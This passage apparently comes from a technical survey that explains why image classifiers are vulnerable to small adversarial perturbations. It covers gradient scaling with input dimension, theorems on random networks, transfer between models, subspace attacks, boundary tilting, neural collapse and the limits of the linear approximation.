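This factor equals 1 only if all gradient entries have the same absolute size. It would be about 1.57 for normally distributed entries, and it is larger when a few entries dominate. The way the test measured step size could therefore account for much of the ratio of about 2.1 between 116 and 55 steps. At equal l2 length, the advantage would be the square root of the factor, or about 1.25 for normally distributed entries. The sign step suits an l-infinity limit, but it reaches an l1 limit quickly because it changes every pixel by the same amount.

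## Why many tiny changes add up

The linear gain of an FGSM step is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. This sum has one term for every input coordinate, so in an image with many pixels, changes too faint to matter individually can have a large total effect. How fast the gain grows with image size depends on whether the entries of g shrink as the number of pixels increases.

### A linear score with many inputs

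Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out for a single linear score, w·x, with n inputs and weights whose average absolute size is m. The step ε sign(w) raises the score by ε|w_i| at each input i, which adds up to

change in score = ε m n

Each pixel changes by at most ε regardless of n, but the change in the score is proportional to n. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score changes by about 0.8 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and by about 150 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", because the score depends on the faint pattern that matches the weights even when the image contains much stronger patterns.

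Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the typical (root-mean-square) change in the score is ε times the l2 norm of w. When all the weights have the same absolute size m, this equals ε m √n, so the aligned step changes the score √n times as much as typical noise, which is 28 times for the digit and 388 times for the photograph. The ratio is smaller when the weights differ in size. For normally distributed weights it is about 0.8√n, or 310 for the photograph.

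Noise is also very unlikely to line up with the weights by chance. For 784 weights of equal size, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, shows that noise has less than a 1 in 40 billion chance of producing even a quarter of the change that an aligned perturbation produces. Random noise can therefore be harmless even if adversarial examples don't lie in the rare "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues proposed. In a linear model, misclassified inputs fill the whole region beyond a flat boundary, but noise hardly moves an image toward that boundary.

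For the same reason, training on noisy images gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST digits with random noise added. FGSM then caused an error rate of 86.2% when the noise was ±ε at each pixel, and 90.4% when it was uniform between −ε and ε. The rate was 89.4% for a network trained without noise and 17.9% for one trained on FGSM examples.

### Square-root growth

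The formula ε m n suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but only if m stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that it doesn't, because engineers give a unit smaller weights when it has more inputs. A unit adds up one term per input, so with weights of a fixed size its output would grow with d. To keep outputs at a steady scale, standard initialisation draws the weights with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d, and the aligned step changes the score by roughly

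ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d

From 784 inputs to 150,528, the predicted growth is therefore about 14-fold instead of 192-fold. The table shows the effect for normally distributed weights, inputs with a mean square of 1 and ε = 0.01:

| Inputs | Typical score | Typical change from random signs | Change from the aligned step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 150,528 | 1 | 0.01 | 3.1 |

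At the largest size, changing every input by 1% of its typical value moves the score by three times its own typical size.

The same growth appears under l1 and l2 budgets if they increase with d so that the typical change per pixel stays constant. Under a fixed l2 budget the growth disappears, because the l2 norm of w stays near 1.

To stop the growth, the gradient entries would have to shrink as 1/d. Starting with smaller weights is impractical because the signal in a deep network would fade from layer to layer and training would fail.

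### From one unit to a deep network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √d rate also holds for a wide class of layered ReLU networks at initialisation, regardless of the number and width of their layers. The main assumptions are:

- The weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.
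- Each ReLU is off half of the time, independently of the weights.
- Every input coordinate has the same pattern of connections to the logits.

The usual initialisation for ReLU networks satisfies the conditions on the weights by design, and the condition on the ReLUs is normally a good approximation. In fully connected networks, every input has the same pattern of connections. This is nearly true of convolutional networks too, apart from effects at the edges of the image.

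The proof counts paths through the network. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the logit whose units are on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. With two hidden layers of n_1 and n_2 units, there are n_1 n_2 possible paths. Different paths are uncorrelated, so the expected square of the sum is the sum of the expected squares. The factor of 2 in the variance cancels the one-half probability that a unit is on. Apart from a constant, this leaves

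n_1 n_2 × 1/(d n_1 n_2) = 1/d

The layer widths cancel, so each entry of a logit's gradient has a typical size of 1/√d. The loss gradient is a sum of the logit gradients weighted by the residual. Because the logit gradients are uncorrelated, each entry of g has a variance of about

((1 − p_y)² + sum over k ≠ y of p_k²) / d

For ten equally likely classes, the numerator is 0.90. The l2 norm of g therefore doesn't depend on d, while its l1 norm grows as √d.

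At initialisation, the typical gap between logits does not depend on d, so the growth is not just an effect of larger logits. The l-infinity distance to a boundary is roughly this gap divided by the l1 norm of the difference vector, and it therefore shrinks as 1/√d.

The theorem doesn't cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Its result changes with average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean. The pooling weights are 1/*a* for a block of *a* values, smaller than the usual 1/√*a*, and by a separate theorem each such layer should divide the logit gradients by √*a*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained three sets of 20 CIFAR-10 networks, which shrank the image by averaging, by taking maxima or by skipping positions. The averaging networks were more robust than the others at nearly the same accuracy, but by less than predicted. Their gradients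 had grown about tenfold during training.

### Image size after training

To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel. This multiplied d by up to 64 without adding information, so by the theorem the l1 norm of g should grow up to eightfold. The networks had the same number of parameters at each size, and their filters covered similar parts of the picture.

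After ordinary training, the average l1 norm on test images grew in proportion to √d. The networks for larger images were more vulnerable, although accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. Enlarging the images doesn't make this result inevitable. A linear model, for example, could divide each original weight equally among the copies of its pixel, which would leave both its scores and the l1 norm of its weights unchanged.

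Training on PGD examples weakened the dependence on image size, and with a large enough training budget the dependence disappeared. Accuracy hardly changed until the dependence was nearly gone, then began to fall. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also ran the comparison on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, at full size (256 by 256 pixels) and at reduced sizes. Vulnerability again increased with image size after ordinary training. However, PGD training achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones, so the real detail in larger photographs helped in a way that enlarging images by copying pixels could not.

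In another experiment, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training, at a range of strengths. They compared each network's average gradient norm with the share of images whose label a PGD attack could change. Networks with similar gradient norms were similarly vulnerable, almost regardless of the training method. FGSM, single l2 steps and DeepFool changed different shares of the labels, but for each attack the share rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

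These tests used very small budgets, 0.5% of the pixel range when comparing training methods and 0.08% when comparing image sizes. The common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is 3.1%. A change of 0.08% is about a fifth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, too small for an ordinary image file to store. Linear estimates are most accurate for small changes, so the close match between gradients and vulnerability may not extend to larger budgets.

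After about 50 passes through the training set, the gradient norms fell on training images and stopped depending on image size, even without robust training. But on test images they rose and continued to scale as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training points, a network's gradients tend to return to their initial properties.

Confidence probably explains part of the gap. As a network fits its training images, the factor 1 − p_y approaches zero on them but stays close to 1 on test images that it confidently misclassifies. Without strong robust training, the average test loss also rose late in training while the test error kept falling. Measuring margins and gradients of the logit differences would help separate a change in confidence from a change in distance to the boundary.

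### One gradient step in random networks

The √d theorem describes the gradient at a single point, and the gradient could change along a step, so the theorem does not prove that a step along the gradient changes the label. Several papers have proved that such a step changes the label for networks with random weights and a single output f(x), whose sign is the predicted class. In a two-class softmax model, f corresponds to the difference between the logits, so a step along its gradient toward the other class is the same as an l2 step that raises the loss.

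In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) study networks with one hidden layer and inputs of length √d. With high probability, neither the size of the output f(x) nor the length of its gradient grows or shrinks with d. If the gradient stayed constant, the distance to the boundary would be |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂, as for linear logits. This distance doesn't grow with d, but the input's length does, so the step needed to cross the boundary is about 1/√d of the input's length. A step of length 1 is 3.6% of the input's length for 784 coordinates and 0.26% for 150,528.

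Most of the proof shows that the gradient barely changes over such a step. With a smooth activation function, the gradient's rate of change is at most about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ReLUs the gradient can jump, but a short step switches few units on or off. For a step of length 1 with 150,528 inputs, the bound from Bubeck and colleagues limits the expected share of units that switch to 1.3%. In their simulations, a gradient step of suitable length changed the output's sign for every sample once a network with one hidden layer had more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units. Networks with up to six hidden layers gave the same result but needed more inputs and units.

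*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the proof to several hidden layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed many more activation functions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved a similar result for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in the image.

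| Result | Network | Relative l2 size of the step | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth or ReLU | Order 1/√d | Widths exponential in d; ReLU widths close to d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed number of ReLU layers | Order 1/√d, with a constant that grows with depth | Depth that grows with d; extremely unequal widths |
| Montanari and Wu | Fixed number of layers, general activations, any widths that grow with d | 1/√d times a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly | Depth that grows with d; explicit success rates for several hidden layers |
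| Daniely and Mehalel | Fixed number of convolutional layers, smooth activations | Order 1/√d if few input values are close to zero | ReLU; widths that increase much between layers |

Montanari and Wu could drop the limit on width because they only needed to calculate how the output changes along the gradient, rather than show that the network is nearly linear in every direction around x. They split the first layer's weights into a part that acts along x and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is independent of the values the hidden units receive at x, which let them do the calculation even though the gradient depends on the weights. Their result rules out the possibility that exponentially wide random networks are safer than narrower ones.

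Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function if its depth grows as a suitable power of d. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but only because it gives almost every input the same output. Montanari and Wu suggest that very deep random networks that still output both labels would have adversarial examples, but that a single gradient step might not find them because the function becomes rougher with depth.

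For convolutional networks, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) had already proved that adversarial examples exist with ReLUs and layers of any width. It did not show how to find them, and the perturbations could be larger than necessary. Daniely and Mehalel's single step succeeds with at least 95% probability. Its length has the smallest possible order, since even a random linear function requires a relative change of about 1/√d.

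### Trained networks and the geometry of data

A network with random weights has not learned anything, so a change in its output is not a mistake in the usual sense. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. The √d growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured after ordinary training suggests that some of the initial behaviour survives. But their PGD-trained networks also started from random weights and could lose the dependence on image size, so training can change the vulnerability that initialisation creates.

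In early experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, the average distortion per pixel was about nine times as large for one MNIST network as for AlexNet. The √d rule predicts a ratio of about 14, which is reasonably close, but the comparison is rough because the two networks also differed in architecture, training images and the classes that the attack targeted.

For trained networks, Montanari and Wu cite a proof that two-layer ReLU networks are not robust if they fit their training set perfectly and it has at most √d examples. The proof doesn't apply to training sets of realistic size, because that limit is about 55 examples for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and 388 for the larger photographs.

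Other explanations attribute adversarial examples to the data. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d and that a classifier divides the sphere into two equal parts. The isoperimetric inequality shows that a flat cut through the centre leaves the fewest points near the boundary. Even then, a random point's distance from the cut is approximately the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so about 95% of points lie within 2 units of the cut, compared with a radius of 388 for inputs with 150,528 coordinates. Any classifier that divides the sphere equally would therefore have adversarial examples close to nearly every input, whatever its architecture or training.

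For a linear score, this is the calculation for random weights with x and w exchanged. Only the angle between x and w matters, so a fixed input with random weights behaves like a random input with fixed weights. The two explanations differ for real images, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases, and argue that higher resolution should, if anything, make classification easier.

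The experiment with copied pixels helps separate the explanations. Copying adds no variety to the images, so the data's geometry gives no reason for vulnerability to increase at a fixed budget per pixel. Yet vulnerability did increase after ordinary training. The data may still contribute to vulnerability at the original resolution, but Montanari and Wu point out that the geometric argument explains why adversarial examples are common, not why a single gradient step finds them so easily.

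Another data-based explanation is that images contain non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can alter. Montanari and Wu note that this explanation is compatible with near-linearity. A network could learn many such patterns and add up their effects almost linearly. The gradient would then show how to change them all at once.

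## Which directions are adversarial

An attacker doesn't have to follow the gradient g exactly. Any step with a large enough component along g raises the loss by a useful amount, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, many such steps can be at right angles to one another. The number of these directions affects whether an attack on one model also works on another, and where they lie relative to the data affects whether a network could be insensitive to them without losing accuracy.

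### Counting orthogonal directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, derived the number of such directions for an l2 budget. Suppose that a full step along the gradient raises the loss by A = ε‖g‖₂ to first order, and that a rise of γ is enough to change the label. A step of length ε along another unit vector u raises the loss by ε g·u, so it succeeds if

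g·u ≥ (γ/A) ‖g‖₂

Now take k of these unit vectors, all at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of g's components along them add up to at most ‖g‖₂². Each square is at least (γ/A)²‖g‖₂², so k can't exceed (A/γ)². The result is

largest number of orthogonal directions = (A/γ)², rounded down, and never more than d

An attacker can reach this limit by choosing k perpendicular directions along the edges of a k-dimensional cube whose diagonal points along g. Each direction then gives 1/√k of the full gain. If a quarter of the full gain is enough, there are 16 such directions, each about 75.5 degrees from g.

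An attacker can also mix the k directions with positive weights and scale the result to length ε, and the gain is at least as large as for a single direction. To first order, the successful steps therefore fill a solid cone around g, which doesn't fit the early picture of adversarial examples as scattered pockets.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the number of adversarial directions on MNIST with a budget of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. They built the directions from one network's gradient, kept those that changed the label, and tried them on a second network.

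| Networks | Directions that fool the first network | Directions that also fool the second | Random mixtures that fool the first | Random mixtures that fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The direction counts are averages per image, and the most vulnerable images had more than 200. The random mixtures presumably used positive weights, because reversing a step also reverses its first-order effect.

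These counts depend strongly on the budget ε. In a two-class linear model, the formula becomes (ε / distance to the boundary)², so halving the budget would reduce 44 directions to 11. The figure of 44 therefore reflects how far a step of length 5 overshoots the boundary and is not a fixed property of the network.

The 44 directions are also consistent with the limit of K − 1 dimensions on the gradients at one point, which is nine for ten classes. To first order, each direction changes the loss only through its component along g. Another test by Tramèr and colleagues supports this. In a network with smooth activations, they used a quadratic approximation of the loss to find the best perturbation at right angles to the gradient step, and that perturbation did not change the label.

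### Transfer between models

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it and sends them to a target whose weights are unknown. The more directions that work on the substitute, the more likely some also work on the target. For the fully connected networks, more than half of the directions also worked on the target. The convolutional networks shared far fewer, although a plain gradient step transferred about 69% of the time.

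Transfer also requires the two models' decision boundaries to lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues moved MNIST digits along adversarial directions and recorded where each network changed its label. An undefended network changed its label after an average distance of 1.64, and a second undefended network's boundary was on average 0.32 from that point. When the second network had trained on adversarial examples, the average gap was 0.63. A step of 2.27 (1.64 + 0.63) would therefore typically cross both boundaries, and the attack used steps of length 5. Some images have larger gaps, but these averages help explain why adversarial training that defeats direct attacks can leave a network vulnerable to transferred ones.

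Some of this agreement comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s by a distance of 4 along the difference between the two class averages, without using any model's gradient. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. Any model that relies on the difference between the averages is partly vulnerable to this shift.

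Two vulnerable models don't have to share their weaknesses, however. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and matching signs in every image of a 7. A quadratic model can detect this signal by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear model can't. On the original digits, adversarial examples transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time. With the added signal, gradient steps still fooled the linear model, and flipping the sign of one pixel relative to the other fooled the quadratic model, but neither perturbation fooled both. Transfer therefore depends on the models using similar features.

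### Attacks confined to a subspace

An attacker may be able to change only part of the input, such as one sensor out of several. If the perturbation must lie in a subspace V, only the part of g inside V matters. Writing this part as Π_V g, the largest linear gain under an l2 budget is

ε ‖Π_V g‖₂

In the original three-class example with a budget of 0.1, restricting the attacker to the first coordinate cuts this gain from 0.049 to 0.0065.

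Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this into a lower bound on the share of inputs that an attacker can fool. As in the theorems on random networks, the classifier has two classes and a single output f. A subspace is useful if, for all but a small fraction r of inputs, it contains at least a fraction *a* of the length of f's gradient. The bound then has roughly this form:

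share fooled ≥ (share of inputs with |f| / ‖∇f‖₂ ≤ a′ε) − r − (share of inputs with weak gradients)

Here |f| / ‖∇f‖₂ is again the estimated distance to the boundary. The number a′ is at most 1 and depends on *a*, the size of the gradient and how quickly the gradient changes. The bound requires the gradient to change slowly or stay nearly constant around each input. A subspace orthogonal to the gradient has *a* = 0, so it gives no first-order gain at any budget.

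Projecting the gradient onto a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space keeps about √(k/d) of its length. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an earlier attack, SimBA, that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time on ImageNet photographs while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of 150,528, or 1.1%. By this estimate, an attack restricted to that many coordinates needs an l2 perturbation about 9.5 times as large as an unrestricted attack does.

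An attacker can do much better with a subspace built from gradients. The attacker collects the gradient directions at many inputs and keeps the few axes that capture the most of their squared length. If these axes contain an average share s of a gradient direction's squared length, then they contain less than a fraction *a* of its length for at most (1 − s) / (1 − *a*²) of inputs. With s = 0.9 and *a* = 0.5, this bound is 13%. When one axis captures enough of the gradients, a single perturbation, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can fool a large share of inputs.

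Dohmatob and colleagues also prove that moving in a random direction is enough to change the prediction when a class's decision region is bounded and its inputs are spread evenly throughout it. That result explains less about real networks, because ordinary noise rarely changes their predictions and images don't fill their decision regions evenly.

For random subspaces, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found a simple rule that covers several norms. Under an lp budget with p greater than 1, the success of PGD depends almost entirely on

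ε × (dimension of V / d)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

A linear model gives the same rule. If the attacker can change a random tenth of the coordinates, the sum of |g_i|^q over those coordinates is on average a tenth of the full sum. The linear gain is ε times the q-th root of this sum, so it shrinks by a factor of about 10^(1/q). The budget has to grow by the same factor to compensate:

| Share of coordinates the attacker can change | Budget needed under l-infinity | Budget needed under l2 |
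|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10 times |

Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on a small MNIST network, a CIFAR-10 network and ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. In each case, the success curves for different subspace dimensions nearly coincided after this rescaling. The rule works less well for l1 budgets, where the best linear step changes only the input coordinate with the largest gradient entry, and success depends on whether the attacker can change that coordinate.

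### Boundary tilting

Godfrey and colleagues think the match with a linear model supports the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in many dimensions. Tanay and Griffin had argued in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that linearity and dimension are not enough to explain these examples.

A linear model with 10,000 inputs can have no adversarial examples in the usual sense. In one experiment, a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest margin, was trained on 5,000 images from each of two classes. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. Following its gradient therefore turns a black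 right half grey and then white, which produces a genuine image of the other class.

The l-infinity budget needed to reach the boundary in this toy case is 0.5, half of the brightness range, for an image of any size. More pixels increase the effect of the attack, but they also increase the margin. Tanay and Griffin object more generally that if the change in the score grows with the number of inputs n, so does the score, and their ratio stays constant. They also enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side. The l2 perturbation needed to fool a linear SVM on 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

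A reply in defense of the dimension explanation is that the ratio stays constant only if the weights stay aligned with the images as n grows. When the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the ratio grows as √n, as in the random networks of the previous section. Enlarging the digits gave the SVM an enlarged copy of its old weights, so they stayed aligned with the images. In a similar experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, deep networks with ordinary training did become more vulnerable as the images got larger.

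The toy case therefore shows that linear behaviour in many dimensions doesn't always cause adversarial examples, though it may sometimes. The rule found by Godfrey and colleagues doesn't settle the dispute either, because it describes how an attack weakens as the attacker loses access to coordinates, whether or not the original perturbation was small. It holds in the toy case too, where an attacker limited to a random tenth of the pixels would need about ten times the perturbation budget.

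Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data because it is tilted. Suppose that every input of one class is at (−1, 0) and every input of the other is at (1, 0). The second coordinate never varies, so the boundary

x_1 + t x_2 = 0

separates the classes perfectly for every value of t. The distance from either point to the boundary is 1/√(1 + t²). With t = 0 this is 1, and the shortest way across is toward the other class. With t = 10 it is about 0.1, and the shortest way across is almost at right angles to the line between the classes. The tilt makes the model ten times as vulnerable without changing a single label in the data.

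Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. In the example with t = 10, this angle is 84 degrees. Tilting the boundary reduces accuracy only slightly if the data vary little in the direction of the tilt. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, they calculate that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes 0.2% of the labels. If the boundary was otherwise aligned with the class averages, this tilt brings it about six times closer to them.

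In their account, overfitting tilts the boundary by using low-variance directions to fit a few more training examples. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, brought their SVM close to a classifier that picks the class whose average is nearer.

### Gradients that point off the data

Training can also leave a tilt in place without overfitting. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study two-class networks with one hidden layer, using training data that lie exactly in a linear subspace. They train only the first layer's weights.

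Each training example changes a hidden unit's weight vector by a multiple of the example. Every example lies in the data subspace, so the part of the weight vector orthogonal to that subspace keeps its random initial value throughout training. This part doesn't affect the network's outputs on the training examples, but it contributes to the input gradient.

Let ℓ be the number of dimensions at right angles to the data, m the number of hidden units and k the number that are on at the input x. With standard initialisation, the frozen part of each weight vector has a squared length of about ℓ/d. Adding these parts over the active units gives a gradient with a squared length of about kℓ/(md). The theorem guarantees at least half of this:

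length of the gradient's off-data part ≥ √(kℓ / (2md))

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). If inputs with 784 coordinates lie in an 86-dimensional subspace and half of the hidden units are on, the bound is 0.47. If the network's output is also 1, the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is at most 2.1, whereas an input with coordinates of typical size 1 has length 28.

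Real images satisfy the assumption only approximately. Melamed and colleagues report that 90% of the variance lies in 86 dimensions for MNIST and 98 for CIFAR-10. The remaining variation gives the other weights at least some training. Images enlarged by copying pixels fit the assumption much better, because neighbouring copies are always equal. Frozen weights could therefore help explain why, in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment, vulnerability still grew with image size after training, although their networks were deeper and convolutional.

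Melamed and colleagues prove in separate theorems that a small step off the data subspace changes the label, and that the same direction, up to sign and length, works for every input in the subspace. The second theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which limits the network to three hidden units when inputs have 784 coordinates. They describe this condition as a technical limitation of the proof.

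The off-data part of the gradient comes from the initial weights, so starting with smaller weights reduces it. Regularisation also reduces it by shrinking every weight at each step. In a test on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights in the first layer of a three-layer network moved the boundary further away for unrestricted attacks and for attacks off the data subspace. They made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace, so off-data gradients explain only part of the network's vulnerability.

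### Equally spaced classes

The last layer of a network offers a case in which an attacker can calculate the gradient's direction exactly. Let h be the feature vector that enters the last layer, with each logit equal to w_k·h. When training continues long after the network has fitted every training example, a pattern called neural collapse often appears. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, describe it for data with equally many examples per class:

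- The feature vectors of each class shrink toward their average.
- Measured from the overall average, the class averages have equal lengths and equal angles between them, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1). For ten classes the angle is 96.4 degrees.
- Each weight vector w_k points in the same direction as the average of its class.

Take h at the average of the true class y, measured from the overall average. All competing logits are then equal, so each competitor has the probability (1 − p_y)/(K − 1). The weight vectors sum to zero, which means that those of the competitors add up to −w_y. Substituting this into the formula for the gradient gives

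gradient with respect to h = −(1 − p_y) × K/(K − 1) × w_y

The gradient points straight away from the true class's vector and favours no competitor. Following it leads to the overall average, where all K classes tie. The shortest route to competitor k instead runs along w_k − w_y, to the midpoint between two class averages. The cosine of the angle between the two routes is

√(K / (2(K − 1)))

For ten classes this cosine is 0.745, an angle of about 42 degrees, so the route along the gradient is about 1.34 times as long as the direct route to one competitor. With two classes the routes coincide. As the number of classes grows, the angle approaches 45 degrees and the ratio approaches 1.41. A targeted attack takes nearly the direct route, since at high confidence its direction is almost exactly w_t − w_y for the target t.

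An attacker changes pixels rather than features, so these ratios don't carry over directly to image perturbations. The layers below h determine how far a small change to the image can move h in each direction. They also break the tie between competitors. Once one competitor is slightly ahead, the softmax gives it more weight, and a multi-step attack turns toward it.

This fits what Su and colleagues observed in VGG and ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ran untargeted PGD on the training images with a budget of 8/255, and every attack succeeded. The altered features landed close in angle to the average of one wrong class rather than gathering around the overall average, though their lengths varied. They call this "cluster leaping". Random noise of comparable size barely disturbed the pattern.

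By contrast, a simple classifier that used only early-layer features to assign each image to the nearest class average was still right on about 40% of the adversarial examples. The attack targeted the full network rather than this classifier, so the 40% doesn't measure how robust the early layers are to a direct attack.

Networks trained on PGD examples also showed neural collapse, and their clean and altered training images formed the same arrangement. But TRADES, which trains a network to give similar predictions for an image and its altered version, produced robust networks without neural collapse. Equal spacing of the classes is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. The collapse is incomplete on test images even after ordinary training, so the balanced calculation is least accurate for the images an attacker is most likely to use.

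### Gradients and image content

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that ordinary networks use vulnerable directions to classify. These directions are therefore not only leftovers from tilting or initialisation, and a network could not discard them without classifying worse. The paper looked for directions in which the decision boundary curves most strongly, averaged over many images. Adding enough of one such direction made the network classify CIFAR-10 images of almost any kind as "frog", while adding another moved frogs out of that class.

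When Jetley and colleagues displayed these directions as pictures, they saw simple textures with no clear connection to the class. For example, the network classified a deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes as a frog. Yet the network's accuracy depended on its response to such patterns, so suppressing that response would reduce both accuracy and vulnerability. This conflicts with boundary tilting as a complete explanation but not as a partial one, because a network can respond both to meaningless off-data directions and to patterns that are predictive but unrecognisable to people.

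Robust networks tend to have gradients that look less like noise. In *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020) show gradients for a handwritten 5 and a photograph of a deer, and those of PGD-trained networks are stronger around the object. To measure whether such gradients point toward another class, they first find the competing class with the nearest linearised boundary. They then compute the cosine of the angle between the gradient of that class's lead over the true class and the vector from x to the closest possible example of the competing class.

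This alignment has a direct connection to robustness. Suppose that x and x′ are examples of two classes on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and that each is the other's nearest class. Then

distance of x to the boundary + distance of x′ to the boundary = ‖x′ − x‖₂ × alignment

In the tilted example with t = 10, the two points are 2 apart and the alignment is 0.0995, so the distances add up to 0.199, compared with 2 when there is no tilt. For a linear model with one point per class, the alignment is the cosine of Tanay and Griffin's angle. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues argue that deep networks need a different reference direction at each input, because their boundaries are unlikely to follow the single line between two class averages.

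For real images, the closest example of another class is unknown, so the experiments used generative networks trained to estimate it. Measured against these estimates, PGD-trained networks had better-aligned gradients than ordinary ones, and training a network to increase the alignment also made it more robust. However, the most robust network was not always the best aligned. Part of the discrepancy may come from errors in the generated examples, and part from curved boundaries, for which the equation above doesn't hold.

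## How far the straight-line approximation holds

The linear estimate L(x) + g·δ treats the gradient at x as if it stayed the same along the whole step. A second-order estimate allows for the change:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The input Hessian H is the d by d matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of input coordinates. After a short step δ, the gradient is approximately g + Hδ.

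### Two sources of curvature

Both the probabilities and the Jacobian in g = Jᵀ(p − e_y) depend on x, so the product rule gives H in two parts:

H = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J + sum over k ≠ y of p_k ∇²(z_k − z_y)

The matrix diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal, and ∇² is a matrix of second derivatives. The first part comes from the softmax and the second from curvature in the logits.

To first order, a step δ changes the logits by Jδ. The softmax part of δᵀHδ is the variance of these K changes, with each class weighted by its probability. A variance is never negative, so this part can only add to the linear estimate. In the three-class example, the linear estimate for the FGSM step with ε = 0.1 is 0.0554, and half the weighted variance of the logit changes is 0.0113. The total of 0.0667 is close to the true rise in the loss, 0.0670.

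With two classes and linear logits, let Δ be the amount by which the competitor gains on the true class. The second-order estimate of the rise is then

(1 − p_y) Δ + ½ p_y (1 − p_y) Δ²

For p_y = 0.9 and Δ = 1, the linear estimate is 0.100, the second-order estimate is 0.145 and the true rise in loss is 0.159. The linear estimate is poor here even though the network is linear up to the softmax. This error doesn't weaken the attack, because with two classes the softmax changes only the length of the gradient.

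The part from the logits can have either sign. In a ReLU network, it is zero inside each linear region, where no hidden unit switches on or off. The logits' curvature lies entirely at the boundaries between regions, where J jumps. Computing H at a single point therefore gives only the softmax part, so the second-order estimate of the rise in loss is never smaller than the linear estimate.

### What a bend does to a step

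Suppose that a network with one hidden layer gives a competitor a lead over the true class of

f(x) = sum over units j of c_j max(0, a_j·x + b_j)

plus a constant. When a step along δ takes unit j past its switching point, the slope of f along the step changes by c_j |a_j·δ|. This holds whether the unit switches on or off. Units with a positive c_j therefore always bend the lead upward, and units with a negative c_j always bend it downward. In deeper networks the sign also depends on the layers above.

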